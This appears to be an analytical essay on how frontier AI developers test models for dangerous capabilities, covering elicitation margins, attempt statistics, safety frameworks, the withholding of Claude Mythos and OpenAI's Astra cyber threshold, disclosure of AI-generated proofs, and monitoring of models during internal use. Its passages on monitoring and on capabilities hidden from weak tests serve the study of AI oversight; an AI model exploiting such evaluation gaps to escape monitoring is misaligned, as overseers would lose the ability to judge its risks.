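To decide whether a new model needs safeguards, a developer only has to know what that model can do. The control that Hoel asked for isn't necessary for this decision, since a dangerous ability is just as dangerous if older models also have it. But a control would help in deciding what to do about models that are already public. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

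### How hard testers have to try

Large developers publish frameworks that link safeguards to the results of such tests. These frameworks began as voluntary policies but have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework if, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold therefore applies to a model together with its tools, so a model that falls short today could cross it next year with the same weights and a better scaffold. The April 2025 version of the framework accounts for this by treating the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower limit on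 what the model can do.

Anthropic previously left a margin below its thresholds for stronger safeguards. Under a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from those thresholds. The policy also treated six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation as a reason for a new full assessment. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to run new tests after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

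Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original had committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), in force since 8 July, provides for risk reports and their review by outside experts.

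Results from mathematics suggest how wide a safety margin may have to be. Google's Colosseum scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on research theorems from 30.3% to 54.0% the same year the model came out. If theorem proving had been a dangerous ability with a threshold of 50%, the model would have scored well below the threshold in its release tests and crossed it later. But in Adamczewski's test on number sequences, elaborate scaffolds did no better than a simple loop with a few tools. A smaller margin may be enough if testers already give the model good tools and a way to check its work.

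Users can also make far more attempts than testers. If a model fails a dangerous task in all 100 of the testers' attempts, its success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, users making another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be confident that users making 1,000 attempts had at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need to see about 58,000 failures in a row. They can't run that many attempts at a task that takes hours, so they have to judge the risk partly from easier tasks.

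A test with a small token budget can be most misleading for the newest models, which generally kept improving with extra tokens in the UK AI Security Institute's study. Two generations could look about equally safe in such a test, even if the newer one could do much more for a user who let it run longer.

OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tests Pro separately where it judges that Pro's extra compute could change the risk. GPT-5.5's results could have been a poor proxy in mathematics, since GPT-5.5 Pro solved five First Proof problems that GPT-5.5 had failed in short trials. OpenAI's approach works only if it can predict which abilities will benefit from more compute.

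First Proof's first round shows how hard it can be to tell whether better results come from better models or from better ways of using them. The best public models proved two of the ten statements in the organisers' own tests, and a week of work by amateurs and professionals with scaffolds added only one more. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI solved eight, at least partially, and calls the gap unexplained. If the companies used stronger unreleased models, they could test those models before release. If they had better ways of using models like the public ones, the public models could do much more than outsiders had shown, and would do it once those methods spread.

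Testing just before release can also be too late, because staff may use a model long before the public does. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The pace surprised the company's mathematicians. A dangerous ability could appear just as quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, therefore also covers the period before release, with closed test environments during research and close monitoring while staff use a model.

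### The same dispute about software flaws

According to The Intrinsic Perspective, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because it considered the model too great a cybersecurity threat, but existing models could also find the flaw used as the main example of that threat.

How much this weakens Anthropic's claim depends on whether those models received the whole program or only the part with the flaw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, and that a model flags 90% of flawed sections but also 2% of sound ones. If testers show it only the flawed section, it succeeds 90% of the time. If they give it the whole program, it also raises about 200 false alarms, and someone has to separate the real flaw from them. A stronger model that raised few false alarms would be far more useful, even though both can find the flaw.

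Hoel's essay doesn't specify what the models received, who ran the test or what interest the testers had in the result. A security company that builds its products on cheaper models would benefit if those models could match Mythos, just as Anthropic benefits if they can't.

Anthropic's case for withholding Mythos rested on more than one flaw. Hoel accepts that the model did markedly better on some benchmarks and was probably a step forward, but thinks it is impossible to separate that gain from the money, talent and compute that Anthropic put into a neglected search. That was true for outsiders who had only the announcement. But a developer could learn a lot by running Mythos and an earlier model on the same whole programs with the same budget, then counting both the flaws and the false alarms.

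If only Mythos can find certain flaws at a reasonable cost, withholding it gives software makers time to fix them. But if public models can find the same flaws through a long search, attackers can run that search too, so software makers need to run it first.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, the first of its models to do so. This finding doesn't show how close OpenAI's earlier models would come with the same tools and as much testing.

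Developers would need to know which old models could do something similar in a better scaffold, because strong safeguards take a lot of compute and developers would not want to apply them to every old model. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Constantin also reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

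### What OpenAI disclosed about its October proofs

OpenAI already publishes comparisons with earlier models in its safety reports. To check GPT-5.5 for misbehaviour, it had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 continue partly finished coding sessions from the same points. It found GPT-5.5 slightly worse in several respects, though nearly all of the problems were minor. When OpenAI began correcting its health scores for answer length, it also recalculated the scores of earlier models. GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5 on the main health benchmark, scoring 56.5 to GPT-5's 57.7. OpenAI's announcement of its October 2026 proofs contains no comparison of this kind.

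The announcement did follow some outside advice. In September, nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI had approached some of them about an advisory board, but they and the company agreed on an independent, unpaid group instead. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies before publishing *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The table compares the group's main requests with what OpenAI did a week later.

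| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | Published them for ten results |
| At least a summary of the model's reasoning | Published summaries for the same ten results |
| The time taken and estimated cost | Gave estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours for the average result |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number attempted, about 4,000 |
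| A computer-checkable version of each proof, as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while exploring alternatives |
| An end to testing advanced problems on private models | Declined |

AGMAI also asked companies to explain how they chose the problems, and encouraged them to publish the model's first drafts. Its steps for an initial release don't include running an earlier model, but outsiders could do much of that work themselves if a company published every prompt, cost and failure. Outsiders have prompts for only ten results, so they can repeat OpenAI's exact conditions for less than 3% of the 372 sets. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimated, twenty attempts at each of those ten results would cost between $20,000 and $200,000. The comparison would still favour the new model, because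 it had already succeeded on all ten.

OpenAI defends its use of private models by saying that testing them on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop better tools for those fields. It also says it is working to release the model responsibly. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) was not satisfied. It accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

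A separate reason OpenAI keeps a model's exact reasoning private is that competitors can use it to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents this as a safety risk, particularly in cybersecurity. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in the company's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries. O'Shei objects that users need to see the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

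OpenAI gave this as a general reason, not to explain its October release. It could justify publishing summaries instead of the full reasoning. It is a much weaker reason for withholding the other prompts, and it does not justify withholding an earlier model's success rate, which would do little to help anyone train a competing model.

### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

A company can also overstate a mathematically correct result. When OpenAI announced its ten results in August 2026, it said the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. In *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Howlett reported mathematicians' objections that two of the most exciting proofs used recent ideas without proper credit. One of these proofs shows that some groups cannot be closely approximated by simpler groups in a particular way. It combined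 ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI then corrected its statement. This did not make the proof any less valid, but the problem had been closer to a solution than the announcement suggested.

Claims about earlier models call for the same care. The table matches wordings to the evidence that would support them, using invented results.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One correct proof from the new model | "This model found a proof." |
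| Twenty attempts by the new model, all reported | "This model found a proof in 8 of 20 attempts, at $200 each." |
| One success by an earlier model that had a hint | "An earlier model can also find a proof if told that one exists." |
| Twenty attempts by each model with the same prompt, tools and budget, with 8 successes against none | "The new model finds a proof far more often than the earlier one at this budget." |
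| Three hundred attempts by the earlier model, all failed | "The earlier model succeeds in less than about 1% of attempts under these conditions." |
| Enough failed attempts by each leading earlier model, using the best known scaffold | "No earlier model we tested is likely to find a proof at this budget." |

OpenAI's original disproof of the unit distance conjecture supports the first wording. Ma's exchange with GPT-5.5 Pro supports the third, provided it adds that an expert chose which idea to pursue. Astra's repeated successes on Erdős problem 74 nearly support the fourth, but only in comparison with the older models as a group.

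The last wording is expensive to support. Showing that an earlier model has at most a 5% chance of finding a proof within a budget of ten attempts takes about 580 attempts, all of them failures. At $100 per attempt, that costs $58,000 for each model on each problem.

Safety reports could use similar wording. "The model failed in all 100 attempts with these tools" is more informative than "the model can't do this" because it lets readers judge how much a more determined user might achieve. It also gives later testers with a better scaffold a result to compare with.

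Outsiders can collect this evidence on an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If OpenAI extended the pilot to comparisons between models, these evaluators could test an unreleased model and its predecessors on the same problems and publish both the failures and the successes.
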